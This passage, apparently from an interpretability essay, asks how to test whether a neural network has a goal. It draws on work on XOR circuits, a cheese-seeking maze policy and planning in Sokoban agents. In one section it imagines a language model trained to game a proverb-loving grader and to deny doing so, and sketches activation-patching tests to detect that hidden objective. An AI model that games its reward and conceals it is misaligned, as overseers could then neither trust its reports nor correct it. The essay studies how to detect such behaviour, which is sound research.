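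One response is to allow only linear recodings such as rotations. In the same model, these fitted well only by the end of training, and the fit roughly tracked the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the restriction formally. Even linear recodings sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the model solved the task. The restriction could also miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by using the same directions at different magnitudes, which a linear recoding can't separate.

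Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the permissive definition and set a higher standard for explanations. They accept that the system with D1 and D2 implements the two-step algorithm in a minimal sense, because one can control it as the algorithm prescribes. But they think a good explanation should also predict what happens on inputs not used to find it. For example, an explanation of how a model checks whether a price lies between two numbers should still hold when the prices are in Turkish lira.

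Testing a recoding on new inputs seems the better filter, and the experiments support it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible recoding on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, its accuracy was low. But the flexible recodings did generalise to unseen sentences with familiar names, so the new inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs. An ordinary held-out test set would have missed the failure.

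### Many explanations of one behaviour

Even without flexible recodings, more than one explanation can pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave perfect answers when run alone. Each of these circuits had, on average, 535.8 consistent assignments of logic gates to its neurons.

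They also started from algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

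The figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because two circuits count as different even if one only adds a harmless connection, and because running a circuit alone shows only that it could do the task, not that the intact network relies on it. But neither objection explains why two different algorithms both passed every interchange intervention. The problem also isn't limited to logic gates, since the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 working circuits.

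Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatic one is that it may not matter which explanation is true if every one allows prediction and control. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms and predict the same results. Another reply is to make the tests stricter, for example by requiring a causal reason for each part an explanation omits, or by using several kinds of evidence. Choosing the smallest circuit would not be enough, since the right one might have an extra neuron.

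The pragmatic reply is weaker for goals than for XOR, because two claims about a goal can agree on every situation anyone has tested and still make opposite predictions about the next one. XOR has four possible inputs (apart from a little noise), so two explanations that agree on all four agree everywhere, as the two formulations of mechanics do.

### The cheese and the corner

This happened in a maze-solving network that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues obtained from earlier researchers and studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The network has 3.5 million parameters and had learned to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze, so heading for the cheese and heading for that corner earned nearly the same reward. Experiments confined to those mazes could not have clearly distinguished the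 two goals.

Mini and colleagues then tested the network on about 5,000 mazes with the cheese in other places. In each maze, the network had to choose at some point between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese 71% of the time.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels are most active at the position on their 16 × 16 grid that corresponds to the cheese, which shows that they carry information about where the cheese is. The experimenters then replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred move changed at the square where the paths divide. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

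These are both parts of the test for a representation, and the difference is good evidence that the network uses the channels to locate the cheese. The results are less clear-cut on a broader measure, shown in the table, which is the average change in move probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
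| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Replacing the cheese-tracking channels, unlike the others, had a larger effect when the cheese was elsewhere, as it should. But it also had a considerable effect when the cheese was in the same place, so these channels must also carry other information that influences behaviour.

Editing the channels also gives some control over where the network goes. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5, in one of these channels, often sent the network to the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this control by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to a target square. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better, so other parts of the network must also respond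 to cheese. The edits worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the corner.

A network can represent where the cheese is without going there. This network sometimes doesn't go to the cheese, and it sometimes doesn't go to an edited location either. The experimenters also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network less likely to go to the cheese, and the network often seemed to behave just as it did with the cheese hidden. Adding it did not make the network more likely to go to the cheese. We would expect this if the channels encode a location and other parts of the network determine whether it goes there. The evidence therefore supports a representation of the cheese's location, but not a component that selects actions for the goal of reaching cheese.

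It isn't clear how to describe the goal. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. Using three distances, they predicted with 82% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71% for always predicting that it would. But the network might instead always prefer cheese to the corner and often fail to detect cheese that is far away. Straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after they accounted for walking distance, which fits a problem with detection. The weaker effect of edits in distant places suggests that detection doesn't fully explain the behavior. One could test the two descriptions by strengthening the signal for distant cheese in mazes where the network ignores it and measuring how often it changes course.

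### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions together look like a plan, with chains of arrows leading from boxes to targets.

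To test whether the network uses this plan, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' direction for "never" along the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Route changed, and source of the directions | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
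|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random probes | 32% | 31% | 4% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can leave the long one as the best alternative. The trained directions did much better, so the network uses these activations as a representation of future moves. The plans also became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move. During training, clear plans appeared at about the same time as the agent became able to solve more levels when given extra time.

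However, the intervention changed the agent's plan without changing its goal. In every successful case, the agent took the longer route and still got the boxes onto the targets. Whatever makes the agent finish the level therefore lies at least partly outside the activations that Bush and colleagues changed.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues looked for the process that builds the plans in a similar network. They labelled the network's 96 channels by hand and found 59 that store future moves. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

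They also changed channels to make the agent take a different next action:

| Channels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Future movements of boxes | 86.3% |
| Future movements of the agent | 53.2% |

The most effective channels for steering hold only the next action. They give almost perfect control because they are close to the output, but they resemble a goal less than any other channel in the table. A high steering success rate therefore doesn't measure how close a component is to the model's goal.

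The weights show how the plans arise. Some weights start short paths next to boxes and targets, and others extend each path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Stronger paths suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to get the network to solve a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They did this by making the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as large. They found similar weights in four other networks trained from different random starts.

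This is the strongest of these cases, because activity, interventions and weights support the same account, and that account led to a successful change outside the training conditions. However, it is an account of planning rather than of the goal. In the main experiments, target squares looked the same as in training and pushing boxes onto them was still the way to win, so those experiments can't distinguish the goal of winning from the goal of pushing boxes onto squares that look like targets. Distinguishing them would require levels where the two goals conflict, such as levels that are won by pushing boxes onto a different kind of square.

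### Testing for a hidden objective

Researchers can't test a language model's goal by moving an object, as they can with the cheese in a maze, and many things in text correlate with the goals it might have. Suppose developers deliberately train a model to seek high marks from an automatic grader that scores answers higher when they contain proverbs, and also train the model to deny doing this. They find an SAE feature that is active when the model answers questions and whenever a text mentions graders.

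The feature carries information about the hidden objective. But the model has presumably learned which outputs the grader scores highly, and it could encode this without acting on it. If ablating the feature makes proverbs rarer, then the feature affects the behaviour, but ablating a feature that merely helps to produce proverbs would also make them rarer.

To test whether the model uses the feature to represent what the grader wants, one could write two prompts, one describing a grader that likes proverbs and the other a grader that likes short sentences. If it does, copying the feature's activation from one run to the other should change the answer's style to suit the grader in the run it was copied from. Copying from another prompt about the same grader should change little. A single feature may be too coarse to hold this difference, so one might have to copy a set of features or a subspace,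 with the usual checks that the patch isn't acting through a dormant pathway.

Showing that the component selects actions for the objective requires more varied tests. The copying should work in essays, code and conversation, and for preferences absent from training. The tests should also include users who dislike what the grader rewards. If the component still makes answers follow the grader, "pleasing the grader" is a good description of it. If it instead makes them follow whoever is mentioned last, it probably has to do with approval in general. Running the same tests on the model from before the special training would show how much of the effect was already there.

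### Goals without a component

All these tests start from a candidate component, but there may be no single component to find, because a network can implement a goal redundantly. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that track the cheese and evidence of other mechanisms elsewhere, so removing the 11 would not remove the network's response to cheese. Similarly, the mice could hold a planned movement in either hemisphere.

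A goal can also lie in how parts are connected. No one has shown that the Sokoban networks have a channel that represents "all boxes on targets". Some channels mark the targets, some weights start paths there, and others extend the paths until they meet those coming from the boxes. Each part does something local, and together they solve the level. Parameter components might describe this arrangement better than groups of units because they can include the weights that connect different channels, but a component that extends paths would still not implement the goal on its own.

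Finally, an agent can appear to have a goal when it only has many separate habits, each suited to one kind of situation. With enough habits, it would behave in familiar situations just like an agent that works out how to reach an outcome. New situations could distinguish the two, because the habits would fail one at a time while a general process would keep finding new ways to reach the same outcome.

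He and colleagues raise the same question about deception, asking whether a system's representations of the truth and of an intention to deceive are in particular places or spread throughout the system. If they are spread out, failing to find a "deception component" is weak evidence that the system doesn't deceive.
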